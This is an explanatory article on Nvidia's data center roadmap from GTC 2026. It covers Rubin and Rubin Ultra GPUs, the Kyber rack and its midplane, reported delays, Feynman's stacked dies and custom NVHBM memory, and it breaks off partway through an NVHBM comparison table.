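# Nvidia's data center roadmap from GTC 2026: the Rosa CPU, Feynman GPUs, optical NVLink and future Groq LPUs

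## What Nvidia announced, and how its AI systems are built

Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most large AI models train and run. On 16 March 2026, at GTC, its annual conference in San Jose, chief executive Jensen Huang presented the company's plans for data center products through 2028. The 2026 product line, Vera Rubin, was already in production. A larger GPU, Rubin Ultra, is due in 2027. For 2028, Huang announced a new GPU called Feynman and a new CPU called Rosa, named after the chemist Rosalind Franklin (Nvidia, 2026). The 2028 systems will also use light to carry some of the traffic that now runs over copper, and include a new inference chip from the team Nvidia hired from the chip company Groq.

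Nvidia's customers need this much notice because they have to arrange money, land, power and cooling before the machines arrive. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026) roughly estimates that machines based on Nvidia technology made up 61 to 77 percent of all server revenue in 2025.

### The roadmap by year

The entries below are Nvidia's own statements. Huang named most of the parts in the keynote (Nvidia, *Transcript*, 2026). The rest come from Nvidia's technical posts and its roadmap slide. The Next Platform, Mashdigi and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) describe the slide part by part.

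| Part | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Rubin: two compute dies, 288 GB of HBM4 memory | Rubin Ultra: four compute dies, 1 TB of HBM4E memory | Feynman: stacked dies, custom memory |
| CPU (general-purpose processor) | Vera | Vera | Rosa |
| LPU (Groq inference chip) | LP30 | LP35, adds the NVFP4 number format | LP40, adds NVLink |
| NVLink (connection between GPUs) | NVLink 6 | NVLink 7 | NVLink 8, with co-packaged optics |
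| Rack design | Oberon | Oberon and Kyber | Kyber |
| Most GPUs joined by NVLink | 72, in one rack | 576, across eight Oberon racks | 1,152, across eight Kyber racks |
| Network adapter | ConnectX-9 | no new part named | ConnectX-10 |
| Data processing unit | BlueField-4 | no new part named | BlueField-5 |
| Ethernet switch | Spectrum-6 | Spectrum-6 | Spectrum-7 |

The details in the columns become less certain from left to right. Nvidia reports on its Vera Rubin product page that server makers are building the systems at scale and shipping them. In March, Huang described the Rubin Ultra chip as "taping out", which means sending a finished design to the factory. Its new rack is in more doubt. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relayed an analyst firm's report of a delay. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026)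 noted that Nvidia then called its roadmap intact without addressing that report. Nvidia disclosed only the stacked dies and the custom memory for the Feynman GPU itself, so any figure for its speed, power draw or number of dies is an inference.

The 2026 roadmap no longer includes the Rubin CPX, a processor for very long inputs that Nvidia unveiled in September 2025. Tom's Hardware took this to mean that Nvidia now prefers the Groq chips, but The Next Platform thought it was too early to rule out the CPX.

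### From the die to the cluster

A die is one piece of silicon. Chip factories print dies through a mask, and a single exposure covers at most about 858 square millimeters, so a design that needs more area has to use several dies. Nvidia mounts them side by side in one package, the finished part that goes onto a circuit board. A Rubin package holds two compute dies, each about as large as the mask allows. Together they have 336 billion transistors and are made on TSMC's 3-nanometer process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The package also has smaller dies for communication. According to the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, one handles the link to the CPU and another, at the opposite end, handles NVLink. Software treats the whole package as one GPU, and "GPU" below means the package.

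High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, sits next to the compute dies in the same package. It holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and the data the model is working on. Rubin has 288 GB of HBM4.

Two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU share a board that Nvidia calls a superchip. Two superchips go into a compute tray, a flat, liquid-cooled unit that slides into the rack. According to Nvidia's technical post on the platform, an Oberon rack holds 18 compute trays, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in total, and 9 trays of NVLink switches. Over two miles of copper cabling, made up of 5,000 cables, runs down the back in four cartridges that come assembled and tested. The full rack, which Nvidia sells as the Vera Rubin NVL72, weighs about 4,000 pounds.

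The cables and switches make the 72 GPUs into a scale-up domain, in which any GPU can read the memory of any other and the group works almost as one machine. The scale-out network, which is ordinary Ethernet or InfiniBand, joins racks into a cluster. The two differ mostly in speed. On Nvidia's current figures, a Rubin GPU reads its own memory at 19.2 terabytes per second, exchanges data with the rest of its domain at 3 terabytes per second, and reaches the scale-out network at 0.45 terabytes per second. For links, Nvidia adds the two directions together, as Patel, Xie and Nishball explained in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (2025), so 3 terabytes per second means 1.5 each way. A model too large for one GPU has to be split, and the pieces exchange intermediate results at every layer. When that traffic leaves the domain, it moves at about a seventh of the speed it would have inside.

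The boundary matters because two systems with the same number of GPUs can divide them differently. Nvidia's reference cluster for 2026, the Vera Rubin POD, has 1,152 Rubin GPUs in sixteen racks. Each rack is a separate domain of 72 GPUs, and the slower network connects the racks. The NVL1152 system on the roadmap for 2028 also has 1,152 GPUs, but in a single domain.

Several other chips keep the GPUs busy:

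- The Vera CPU, with 88 cores, runs ordinary programs, prepares data and hands work to the GPUs.
- The NVLink switch routes traffic among the GPUs of a scale-up domain.
- ConnectX-9 is the network adapter through which a GPU sends data to other racks.
- BlueField-4 is a data processing unit that takes over networking and storage chores; Wccftech describes it as a 64-core CPU combined with a ConnectX-9.
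- Spectrum-6 is the Ethernet switch that connects racks, and it comes with co-packaged optics, which turn electrical signals into light inside the switch package itself.
- The Groq LP30, which Nvidia also calls the Groq 3 LPU, keeps model weights in fast memory on its own die and speeds up the production of answers.

Rubin brings the total to seven chips, which Nvidia sells in five kinds of rack: the NVL72; a rack of 256 Vera CPUs for running the programs and simulated environments that AI agents use; a rack of 256 LPUs; a storage rack; and a networking rack (Nvidia, 2026).

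### Arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth

Most of a GPU's specification sheet comes down to two numbers. The arithmetic rate is how many calculations it performs per second, in petaflops (10¹⁵ operations per second) or exaflops (10¹⁸). Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second it can move between its HBM and its compute dies. For Vera Rubin, the baseline for everything later on the roadmap, Nvidia now lists these figures:

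| | One Rubin GPU | One NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic, inference (sparse) | 50 petaflops | 3.6 exaflops |
| 4-bit arithmetic, training (dense) | 35 petaflops | 2.52 exaflops |
| HBM4 capacity | 288 GB | 20.7 TB |
| HBM4 bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth | 3 TB/s | 216 TB/s |

Nvidia labels its headline figure of 50 petaflops as sparse, meaning it assumes the chip can skip zeros in the data. The dense figure, without skipping, is 35 petaflops. The number format matters even more. The same GPU reaches 17.5 petaflops with 8-bit numbers and only 4 with 16-bit ones, so a petaflop figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many bits each number has.

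The figures in the two bandwidth rows have also fallen since the spring. The specification that Wccftech reproduced listed 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for each GPU, and Nvidia's March post has the same NVLink figure. The current figures are 13 and 17 percent lower, respectively. Difficulties at the memory makers probably explain the lower memory figure. SemiAnalysis had reported that Nvidia asked them for speeds well above the industry standard, that they were struggling to reach those speeds, and that the first shipments would probably deliver closer to 20 terabytes per second than 22. There is no similar explanation for the lower NVLink figure, and Nvidia gives no reason for either change on its page. Capacity and arithmetic rate have not changed.

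The two numbers matter at different stages of inference, the running of a trained model. *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) divides inference into two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the whole input at once. It uses each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so arithmetic limits its speed. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time and can't start a token until it has finished the previous one, so memory limits its speed.

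To produce one token, the GPU has to fetch every weight that takes part in the calculation. If memory delivers *B* bytes per second and each token needs *W* bytes of weights, then

tokens per second for one user ≤ *B* ÷ *W*

however fast the arithmetic is.

A model with 200 billion weights in a 4-bit format, or half a byte per weight, takes up 100 GB (slightly more in practice) and fits easily on one Rubin GPU. If the model uses every weight for every token, the GPU has to read all 100 GB each time it generates a token for a single user. At 19.2 terabytes per second it can do that 192 times a second, so the user gets at most 192 tokens per second. At the original 22 terabytes per second, the limit would have been 220. Each weight needs about two operations per token, or 400 billion in all, and at 35 petaflops the GPU could do that 87,500 times a second. That is roughly 450 times as often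 as it can read the weights, so serving one user leaves almost all of its arithmetic capacity unused.

Operators use the surplus to serve many people at once. One pass through the weights can produce a token for each of several hundred users, which multiplies the total output while barely changing each person's speed. However, each user has a separate KV cache, the model's stored record of the conversation so far, and the GPU has to read that cache for every token it generates for that user. Patel and colleagues point out that a larger batch of users barely helps with this part of the work. With long conversations, the real speed therefore falls well short of *B* ÷ *W*.

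Other techniques raise the ceiling. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, so *W* covers only a fraction of the weights. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Patel and colleagues estimate that this usually gains 1.5 to 2 tokens per pass. Strictly speaking, the bound therefore applies to passes, not tokens. Operators can also spread the weights over many GPUs, each of which reads only its own share, so that *B* becomes the sum of their bandwidths. For the 200-billion-weight model on a full rack, that would in theory allow 14,000 tokens per second. No real system comes near this, because the GPUs have to wait for one another's results at every layer, and the waiting soon takes longer than the reading.

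Huang made the same point on stage with far less optimistic numbers. A chip has limited area to divide between the arithmetic needed for high total output and the bandwidth needed for fast answers, so Huang called the two goals "enemies of each other". He conceded that the NVL72 "runs out of steam" for lack of bandwidth when a service gives each user 1,000 tokens per second, where 400 had been enough. He said this while pitching the Groq chips, but the claim fits the formula.

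*B* ÷ *W* explains much of the roadmap. Custom HBM and the LPU's on-die memory raise *B* for a single chip, and larger scale-up domains raise it by letting more GPUs share one model. NVFP4, a 4-bit format, halves *W* compared with 8-bit weights. More petaflops speed up training, prefill and large batches, but don't raise *B* ÷ *W*, so they do little for a lone user waiting for an answer. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), an independent comparison with the previous generation, puts Rubin's bandwidth at 2.74 times its predecessor's and lists decoding with large KV caches among the workloads that benefit. Under the revised specification, the ratio is closer to 2.4.

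### What the NVL numbers count

Nvidia names its systems after the number of GPUs in the scale-up domain, but it has twice changed what it counts as a GPU. The Blackwell generation, on sale since 2024, has two dies in each package, and Nvidia called a rack of 72 packages NVL72. At GTC in March 2025, Huang said that "Blackwell was named wrong", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*, and Nvidia began counting dies. The coming Rubin rack, with the same 72 packages in the same Oberon frame, became NVL144. By 2026 Nvidia had gone back to counting packages. The Next Platform wrote that the company had been "confusing itself and more than a few customers".

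The old names survived the change and now belong to different machines:

| Name | What it meant in 2025 | What it means in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | 72 Rubin packages (144 dies) in one Oberon rack | 144 Rubin Ultra packages (576 dies) in one Kyber rack |
| NVL576 | 144 Rubin Ultra packages (576 dies) in one Kyber rack | 576 Rubin Ultra packages (2,304 dies) in eight Oberon racks |

So the machine that Nvidia called NVL576 in 2025 corresponds to today's NVL144, and today's NVL576 is four times as large. "Rubin Ultra NVL576", planned for 2027, can therefore mean a single rack in an article from 2025 and a row of eight racks in one from 2026. Performance figures for NVL144 or NVL576 can be compared safely only after checking the year or, better, the number of packages.

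In 2026, the trade press still disagreed about which GPU generation the 576-GPU system belongs to. Tom's Hardware listed it with the Feynman products of 2028. Nvidia's technical post lists it as one of three Rubin Ultra sizes, alongside NVL72 and NVL144, and Nvidia has already built a working prototype of the same layout from Blackwell-generation parts. Patel and colleagues also place it with Rubin Ultra, but they expect Nvidia to make it only in small numbers, for testing. If they are right, most Rubin Ultra buyers will choose between 72 GPUs in the familiar Oberon rack and 144 in Kyber.

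## Rubin Ultra and the Kyber rack: the planned step for 2027

Rubin Ultra is roughly two Rubin GPUs in one package. Nvidia announced it in March 2025 with four compute dies, each as large as the factory's mask allows, and heise's *Kyber Rack* puts its arrival in the second half of 2027. The announced design performs 100 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic, exactly twice Rubin's rate. Its 1 TB of HBM4E, the next version of Rubin's HBM4, is about three and a half times Rubin's 288 GB because the package has room for sixteen stacks of memory chips.

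The published memory bandwidth for Rubin Ultra looks out of date. The Next Platform lists 32 terabytes per second per package and wonders why Nvidia would run the memory at half its theoretical maximum of 64, perhaps to save power and limit heat. Data Center Dynamics reported 4.6 petabytes per second for a rack of 144 packages in March 2025, which is also 32 terabytes per second per package, so the figure had not changed in a year. It gives each of the package's four dies 8 terabytes per second, less than the 9.6 a Rubin die gets today from an older type of memory. Nvidia will probably revise the figure upward. At 32 terabytes per second, the 200-billion-weight model from the earlier example could produce at most 320 tokens per second for one user, against 192 on Rubin.

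Estimates of NVLink speed differ even more. Patel and colleagues give each Rubin Ultra 14.4 terabits per second in each direction, or 3.6 terabytes per second as Nvidia counts it, with both directions added together. Nvidia originally promised the same speed for Rubin, which has half the computing power. The Next Platform expects twice that speed for Rubin Ultra, and Nvidia's 2025 total for the whole rack, 1.5 petabytes per second, works out to more than 10 terabytes per second for each package. Patel and colleagues also doubt their own low figure. Supply chain evidence points to a new NVLink switch no faster than the old one, but they find that illogical and suspect the real switch is twice as fast.

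Nvidia showed Rubin Ultra circuit boards at GTC 2026, but heise noticed covers over the GPU positions and presumed that no finished samples existed yet. Tom's Hardware thought the package looked relatively small and speculated that the dies might be stacked.

### How Kyber fits 144 packages into a rack

Kyber holds twice as many packages as Oberon, the current rack. Its compute trays stand upright, and liquid cooling is standard. Each tray carries four Rubin Ultra GPUs and two Vera CPUs, according to Patel and colleagues. A rack has two enclosures of 18 compute trays each, for a total of 36 compute trays, 144 GPUs and 72 CPUs. Another 12 trays hold six NVLink switches each.

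The midplane, a large circuit board with connectors on both sides, replaces Oberon's cables. Each enclosure has one, between the compute trays and the switch trays. A GPU's signal leaves its tray through a connector, crosses the midplane through copper lines inside the board, and enters a switch tray on the other side. The switches are too far from the midplane for ordinary circuit-board wiring, so short copper cables still carry the signal over the last stretch.

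This is the second version of the design. The 2025 prototype had four enclosures and 72 thinner trays, each with two GPUs and two CPUs. The number of GPUs has stayed at 144, while the number of CPUs has halved. Patel and colleagues based their description on prototypes and expect Nvidia to redo parts of the rack for Rubin Ultra, so the counts may change again.

Tom's Hardware noted that the nearly cable-free trays simplify assembly and that Nvidia could also sell them complete. Nvidia's partners would then assemble racks instead of designing their own boards.

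In March 2025, Huang gave a power figure of 600 kilowatts for the rack, which was then called NVL576 and had 2.5 million parts. That is about 4.2 kilowatts per GPU package, including its share of the CPUs, switches and other components. Nvidia did not repeat the figure when it showed the revised rack in 2026, but the number of packages is the same, so there is no obvious reason for a large change.

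Almost all of that electricity turns into heat. If the cooling water warms by 10 degrees Celsius on its way through, the rack needs about 14 liters per second.

Supplying power is also a problem. Current racks distribute electricity at around 54 volts, so delivering 600 kilowatts takes about 11,000 amperes. At 800 volts it takes only 750. The loss in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so the same copper would lose about 1/220 as much power. In October 2025 NVIDIA said more than 20 industry partners were preparing chips, components and power systems for 800-volt direct-current data centers to support Kyber. Buyers therefore have to plan for new electrical equipment along with the rack. Coinlive, relaying another outlet's account of SemiAnalysis's research, reported that large shipments of the 800-volt equipment would slip to 2028. This is third-hand, but it would fit with what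 SemiAnalysis later wrote about the rack.

### The rack arithmetic and the "4X"

A full Kyber rack with the announced chip would have 144 packages at 100 petaflops each, for a total of 14.4 exaflops of 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rounded this to 15 exaflops in 2025. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack reaches 3.6 exaflops. Kyber would reach four times that because it would have twice as many packages, each twice as fast.

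Some press accounts attach the factor of four to the wrong machine. ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026), for instance, has Kyber offering four times the performance of a Blackwell NVL72. The Next Platform's figures for single GPUs rule that out:

| Oberon rack of 72 GPUs | Petaflops per GPU (4-bit) | Exaflops per rack | Kyber's advantage |
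|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (B200) | 10 | 0.72 | 20 times |
| Blackwell Ultra (B300) | 15 | 1.08 | 13 times |
| Vera Rubin | 50 | 3.6 | 4 times |

Nvidia claimed 14 times the performance of the Blackwell Ultra rack, which matches the rounded figure of 15 exaflops. Rubin's figure is for sparse arithmetic, and Rubin Ultra's presumably is too. If the dense rate is again 70 percent of the sparse rate, Kyber would deliver about 10 exaflops, still nine times as much as a Blackwell Ultra rack. The mistake may come from counting dies, since Kyber was to hold 576, four times the 144 in both the Blackwell and Rubin versions of NVL72.

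The rack would have 144 TB of HBM. Nvidia's 2025 figure of 365 TB of "fast memory" also includes the memory attached to the CPUs. In August, *Серверная ИИ-стойка Nvidia Стойка Kyber NVL144 будет иметь 340 ТБ памяти* (MPAK, 2026) put the total at 340 TB and the price at $41.6 million, or about $290,000 per GPU package. The price is best treated as an estimate, since the rack is not yet on sale.

### Why the midplane is hard to make

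A circuit board is a stack of copper layers with insulation between them. Manufacturers etch narrow copper lines into each layer and join the layers with metal-plated holes. Unlike cables, two lines on the same layer can't cross, so a board with many crossings needs many layers.

The lanes on Kyber's midplanes cross many times. Patel and colleagues count 72 lanes per GPU, enough for one to each of the 72 switches. Each midplane serves 72 GPUs, so it must carry 72 × 72 = 5,184 lanes, and each GPU's lanes must spread to all 12 switch trays. Each lane is a pair of lines with opposite signals, so each midplane has more than 10,000 lines.

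The most detailed specification comes from an unnamed technical analysis, which 龙 relayed for Chinese investors in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*. It describes 78 layers, made by pressing together three 26-layer boards, with lines and gaps at most 25 micrometers wide, about a third of the width of a human hair. Nvidia has not confirmed these figures in its public descriptions of the rack, so they remain supply-chain reporting.

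Even if each lane had only a one in 10,000 chance of a fault, around 40 percent of midplanes would have at least one bad lane. A factory can test Oberon's cables and throw away the bad ones before building them into a cartridge, but it can't reach a line buried in the middle of 78 layers once they have been pressed together. The layers also have to line up closely enough for each drilled hole to hit its target, and pressing three finished boards into one adds another chance of misalignment.

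Signal loss makes the design harder still. A lane of 200 gigabits per second works at frequencies of around 50 gigahertz, where the insulation absorbs a noticeable part of the signal. The current also flows mostly in the outermost third of a micrometer of the copper, so even slight surface roughness weakens the signal. Wider lines would lose less, but fewer of them would fit on a layer. NVLink also now sends data in both directions at once through the same pair of lines, so the receiver has to subtract its own outgoing signal to recover a much fainter incoming one. Every reflection from a connector or a drilled hole makes that recovery harder.

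The materials in 龙's account, chosen to limit signal loss, are a top-grade copper-clad laminate called M9, quartz-fiber cloth, and PTFE, the polymer in nonstick pans. All absorb less of a fast signal than the glass fiber and epoxy in an ordinary board. But they are awkward to work with, because quartz wears out drill bits and PTFE is soft and bonds poorly to other layers.

According to that account, the board has to support rates above 448 gigabits per second, but Patel and colleagues describe lanes of 200 and write that Nvidia could not double the electrical speed to 448. Perhaps the higher number is the sum of both directions, which is how Nvidia counts elsewhere.

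The same technical analysis estimated that a 144-GPU rack that went back to cables would need more than 20,000 of them and weigh over 30 percent more. The lane count gives half as many pairs, so that figure may be a count of single wires. Either way, it is at least double what Oberon has now. Nvidia could also recover some signal strength by attaching copper cables directly to the switch package, and Patel and colleagues understand that it has told suppliers to prepare for this. That would help on the switch side, but the signal would still have to cross the midplane.

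### The reports of July 2026

On 6 July 2026, SemiAnalysis published six posts on X about the 2027 products. It first claimed that Kyber NVL144 had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028, because the midplane was still too hard to manufacture. Huang had presented the rack on stage less than four months earlier. SemiAnalysis also cast doubt on the larger system of eight Oberon racks, which depends on optical links.

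The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* blamed the delay on a single circuit board, and Quartz (2026) reported falling shares among Asian suppliers. The Decoder wrote that analysts mostly attributed the falls to profit-taking, not to fears about AI spending. These articles all go back to the same posts, so their number adds little to the evidence. The claim is plausible given what the board has to do, but it still comes from only one firm.

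SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra and kept only a two-die version with about half the performance. This claim has somewhat better support, because Wccftech had relayed an earlier report that Nvidia changed to two dies because of warping. Four full-size dies cover up to 3,400 square millimeters before the memory is added. Silicon and the material underneath expand at different rates when they heat up, so a package of that size tends to bend, which breaks connections.

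Wccftech and SemiAnalysis disagree about the consequences. According to Wccftech, Nvidia would put two smaller packages on the board instead of the one large package it had planned, with no loss of computing power or memory. SemiAnalysis wrote that performance would be halved. They can both be right about the chip itself, since a package with half the dies has half the computing power. Whether the rack loses any computing power or memory depends on whether it has room for twice as many packages.

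Nvidia never announced the last product in the posts, NVL72x2, which would have joined two back-to-back Oberon racks with copper to make a scale-up domain of 144 GPUs without a midplane. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia dropped it after cloud companies objected strongly to the odd layout and the work of running it. Patel and colleagues had described a related idea in March, with two Kyber racks side by side and 288 GPUs, so suppliers were evidently looking at several ways to extend copper connections beyond one rack. Nvidia has little reason to confirm or deny that it dropped NVL72x2, since the product was never on its roadmap.

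Nvidia replied to the reports, "Our roadmap is intact." Shilov quoted the reply, and TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026) and Li's *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (2026) treated it as a denial. The denial is weak because a roadmap can mean a list of products or a list of dates, and Nvidia gave neither a month for Kyber nor a number of dies for Rubin Ultra. Nvidia also didn't say that it had a working midplane, which it could have said if it had one.

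Suppliers in Taiwan were less worried than investors. Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, reported that sources there did not expect the problem to change Nvidia's chip roadmap, its market dominance or server supply chains. This is plausible, and it would hold even if SemiAnalysis were right, because the same factories can keep building Oberon racks and SemiAnalysis itself expected Nvidia to make up the shortfall by selling many more of them.

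Nvidia's announcements in the following months were mostly about Vera Rubin. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), on 26 August, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that production shipments of Vera Rubin had begun that month and would bring in about a fifth of data center revenue in the next quarter. Her prepared remarks did not mention Rubin Ultra or Kyber. At the October summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, Nvidia contributed its Vera Rubin rack and compute tray designs. *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs* (Dotson, 2026) also described MGX 1.2, a new version of Nvidia's modular rack standard with common parts for liquid cooling, power and connections inside the rack. Those designs are for the generation now shipping, so they aren't evidence for or against a 2027 date for Kyber.

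### What a two-die chip would cost per rack

If SemiAnalysis is right on both counts, buyers in 2027 will get a two-die Rubin Ultra in an Oberon rack. The table compares this with the other possible combinations, on the assumption that the two-die chip has exactly half the compute and memory of the announced one.

| Rack | GPU packages | Exaflops (4-bit) | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin in Oberon, shipping now | 72 | 3.6 | 20.7 TB |
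| Four-die Rubin Ultra in Kyber, as announced | 144 | 14.4 | 144 TB |
| Four-die Rubin Ultra in Oberon | 72 | 7.2 | 72 TB |
| Two-die Rubin Ultra in Kyber | 144 | 7.2 | 72 TB |
| Two-die Rubin Ultra in Oberon | 72 | 3.6 | 36 TB |

Using the smaller chip would halve the rack's announced computing power, and using the smaller rack would halve it again, to 3.6 exaflops. That is no better than the Vera Rubin rack of the year before. The clear gain would be in memory, with about 1.7 times that rack's capacity. The extra memory would help with long conversations and large batches of users, but the overall step would be much smaller than the one Nvidia announced.

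Four Oberon racks contain the same 576 dies as one Kyber rack and together reach the same 14.4 exaflops, so no performance is lost per die. A customer can therefore buy the four racks to get the same compute, and the effect on the world's total supply of compute depends on how many dies Nvidia can get. But each Oberon rack remains a separate scale-up domain, so the customer doesn't get a larger one. SemiAnalysis saw this as an opportunity for AMD's MI500X and Google's chips, which could offer larger domains than Rubin Ultra.

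In Wccftech's version, by contrast, if Kyber eventually arrives with two small packages in each of its 144 positions, it will have 288 packages and the full 14.4 exaflops announced.

A two-die Rubin Ultra might also be faster than the table assumes. Blackwell Ultra has the same number of dies as Blackwell, and Nvidia still raised its 4-bit rate from 10 petaflops to 15. The same 50% increase over Rubin would give 75 petaflops per package and 5.4 exaflops per Oberon rack. The announced Kyber rack would have 2.7 times that rate.

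## The Feynman GPU: stacked dies and custom memory

Nvidia has confirmed almost nothing about Feynman apart from stacked dies, custom HBM and a 2028 release. In the remarks Tom's Hardware quoted, Huang said that it "has a new GPU, of course" and moved on to the chips around it. In August 2026 Nvidia gave some detail about its custom memory but didn't mention Feynman. Everything else comes from suppliers, analysts and the press.

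| Feature | Who it comes from |
|---|---|
| Release in 2028 | Nvidia |
| Stacked dies | Nvidia |
| Custom HBM | Nvidia |
| Memory controller inside the HBM stack | Nvidia, for unnamed "future GPUs" |
| Bottom die of the HBM stack on TSMC's 3-nanometer process | Press reports |
| Compute dies on TSMC's A16 process | Supply-chain reports |
| Packaging or wafers from Intel | A financial analyst, and rumors |
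| At least eight compute dies | The Next Platform's inference |
| Speed, memory capacity, power draw | No figures from Nvidia |

### Joining dies side by side and vertically

The 858-square-millimeter limit on die size comes from the exposure machine, which projects the mask's pattern onto a wafer at one-quarter scale. A standard mask gives a field of 26 by 33 millimeters.

In Nvidia's current packages, the dies sit side by side on a thin layer with very fine wiring. A signal goes down through a solder bump, sideways through the wiring and up into the neighboring die. TSMC calls this family of methods CoWoS. All traffic between two dies crosses the edge where they meet, which is at most 33 millimeters long. A signal from the center of one die to the center of the next travels about 26 millimeters. The package also grows with every die, and the reported warping of the four-die Rubin Ultra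 suggests this approach is near its limit.

Stacking puts the second die on top of the first, so two dies fit in the footprint of one. TSMC calls its version SoIC. The factory polishes two surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, with tiny copper pads level with the insulation around them. It presses the surfaces together so that the insulation sticks, then heats them until the copper expands and the facing pads fuse. Copper-filled holes carry signals and power vertically through the silicon.

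Without solder, the connections can be much closer together. Bumps 40 micrometers apart give 625 connections per square millimeter, while pads 10 micrometers apart give 10,000, or more than eight million over a full-size die. The distance between the two dies also falls from millimeters to tens of micrometers, and a shorter wire takes less time and energy to charge. Denser, shorter connections therefore provide higher bandwidth, less delay and lower power, the advantages that suppliers attribute to SoIC in IT之家's *消息称英伟达下一代 GPU“Feynman”使用台积电A16制程* (2026), which relays a report from the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes.

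SoIC can bond single dies to a wafer or bond two whole wafers together. Bonding whole wafers is quicker, but it joins some good dies to bad ones. If 80 percent of the dies on each wafer work, only 64 percent of the pairs will. A factory that places dies one at a time can test them first, which matters a lot for dies as large and expensive as Nvidia's.

### Heat and power delivery

A two-die stack has twice the silicon of a single die but the same surface for getting rid of heat. Suppose a full-size die uses 1,000 watts, half the power of the 2,000-watt accelerator in an example from an NVIDIA technical post. That is about 1.2 watts per square millimeter, roughly 15 times as much as a kitchen hotplate. A stack of two would give off 2.3 watts per square millimeter. With the same cold plate, the temperature difference between chip and cooling water rises in proportion to the heat, so if a single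 die runs 35 degrees Celsius above the water, the stack would run about 70 degrees above it. The lower die would be hotter still, because its heat has to pass through the upper one.

Electricity arrives from the other side, through the package. At around 0.8 volts, a die drawing 1,000 watts needs 1,250 amperes, so a stack of two needs 2,500 amperes through the same footprint. Half of that current has to pass up through the lower die in copper columns, which take up room that transistors could have used. The path also needs very low resistance, because even ten millionths of an ohm would lower the voltage by 25 millivolts, about 3 percent of the supply.

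There is no good place in the stack for a second hot die, because any position close to the power at the bottom is far from the cold plate on top. Designers can run both dies more slowly, arrange the busiest circuits so that they don't overlap, or fill one layer with something that uses less power.

### What the second layer might contain

The obvious candidate for a low-power layer is cache, fast SRAM that holds data the GPU is about to reuse. The Next Platform calls this relatively easy and says it would still leave room for more GPU cores, presumably because cache would no longer take up space on the compute die. SRAM uses little power when nothing is reading it. Its cells have also barely shrunk in the latest manufacturing processes, so a cache die can use an older, cheaper process.

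AMD already sells chips with stacked dies. In 2022 it began selling processors with cache on top of the compute die, and in 2024 it moved the cache underneath so that the compute die touched the cooler. Its MI300 data center GPUs, on sale since 2023, also have compute dies sitting on dies that hold cache and connections.

A cache layer wouldn't hold a large model, though. Groq's LP30, a chip designed around SRAM, has half a gigabyte of it, going by The Next Platform's figures for a full rack, which is enough for about a billion 4-bit weights. The GPU would still have to read the 200-billion-weight model from the earlier example out of HBM for every token, so the limit *B* ÷ *W* would hardly change. Cache helps more with data that the GPU reuses within a short time, such as intermediate results.

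Stacking compute on compute could nearly double the arithmetic in the same footprint, which would help training and prefill. But it brings the full heat problem and adds no memory bandwidth. HBM stacks sit around the edges of the compute dies, and a second layer of compute doesn't make room for more of them, so nearly twice the arithmetic would have to share the same memory.

"Die stacking" covers both designs, though some of the press assumes the more ambitious one. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU*, thought Feynman could well be Nvidia's first product with stacked GPU dies, and Jon Peddie Research wrote that Huang had confirmed it. The Next Platform left open a combination of the two designs. Because of the heat, a compute layer on top of cache or connection circuits seems the more likely first step.

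### Moving the memory controller into the stack

An HBM stack consists of memory dies on top of a base die. The base die is the only route for signals between the memory and the GPU, according to an analyst at the research firm TrendForce cited in *英伟达要生产定制化NVHBM?* (郑, 2026). Memory makers traditionally produced base dies on their own processes, which suit memory cells better than dense logic. Since HBM4, some suppliers have switched to 12- or 4-nanometer logic processes.

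A denser process leaves room on the base die for circuits that do more than pass signals along. On 26 August 2026 Nvidia announced NVHBM, in which the base die also contains the memory controller, the circuit that refreshes the memory cells and schedules reads and writes. This controller has traditionally been on the main die, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power*.

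Nvidia is selling NVHBM to companies that design their own AI chips and connect them with NVLink, starting with Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs. Nvidia described it as "built on the same technology that NVIDIA will use for future GPUs", and Feynman is the only GPU on the roadmap listed with custom HBM. Although the announcement wasn't about Feynman, it is fairly safe to infer that Feynman will use this technology. HardverFokusz.hu's *Saját NVHBM memóriát fejleszt az NVIDIA* (2026) states this as fact but gives no source.

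Standard HBM exchanges data with the GPU over a very wide set of lines, and the circuits that drive those lines take up valuable space along the edge of the compute die. Nvidia designs both ends of the NVHBM connection, so it can make the connection narrower and run each line faster. In its technical post, NVIDIA compares the result with standard HBM4E:

| | NVHBM compared with HBM4E |
|---|---|
| Bandwidth per stack | up to 30% more |
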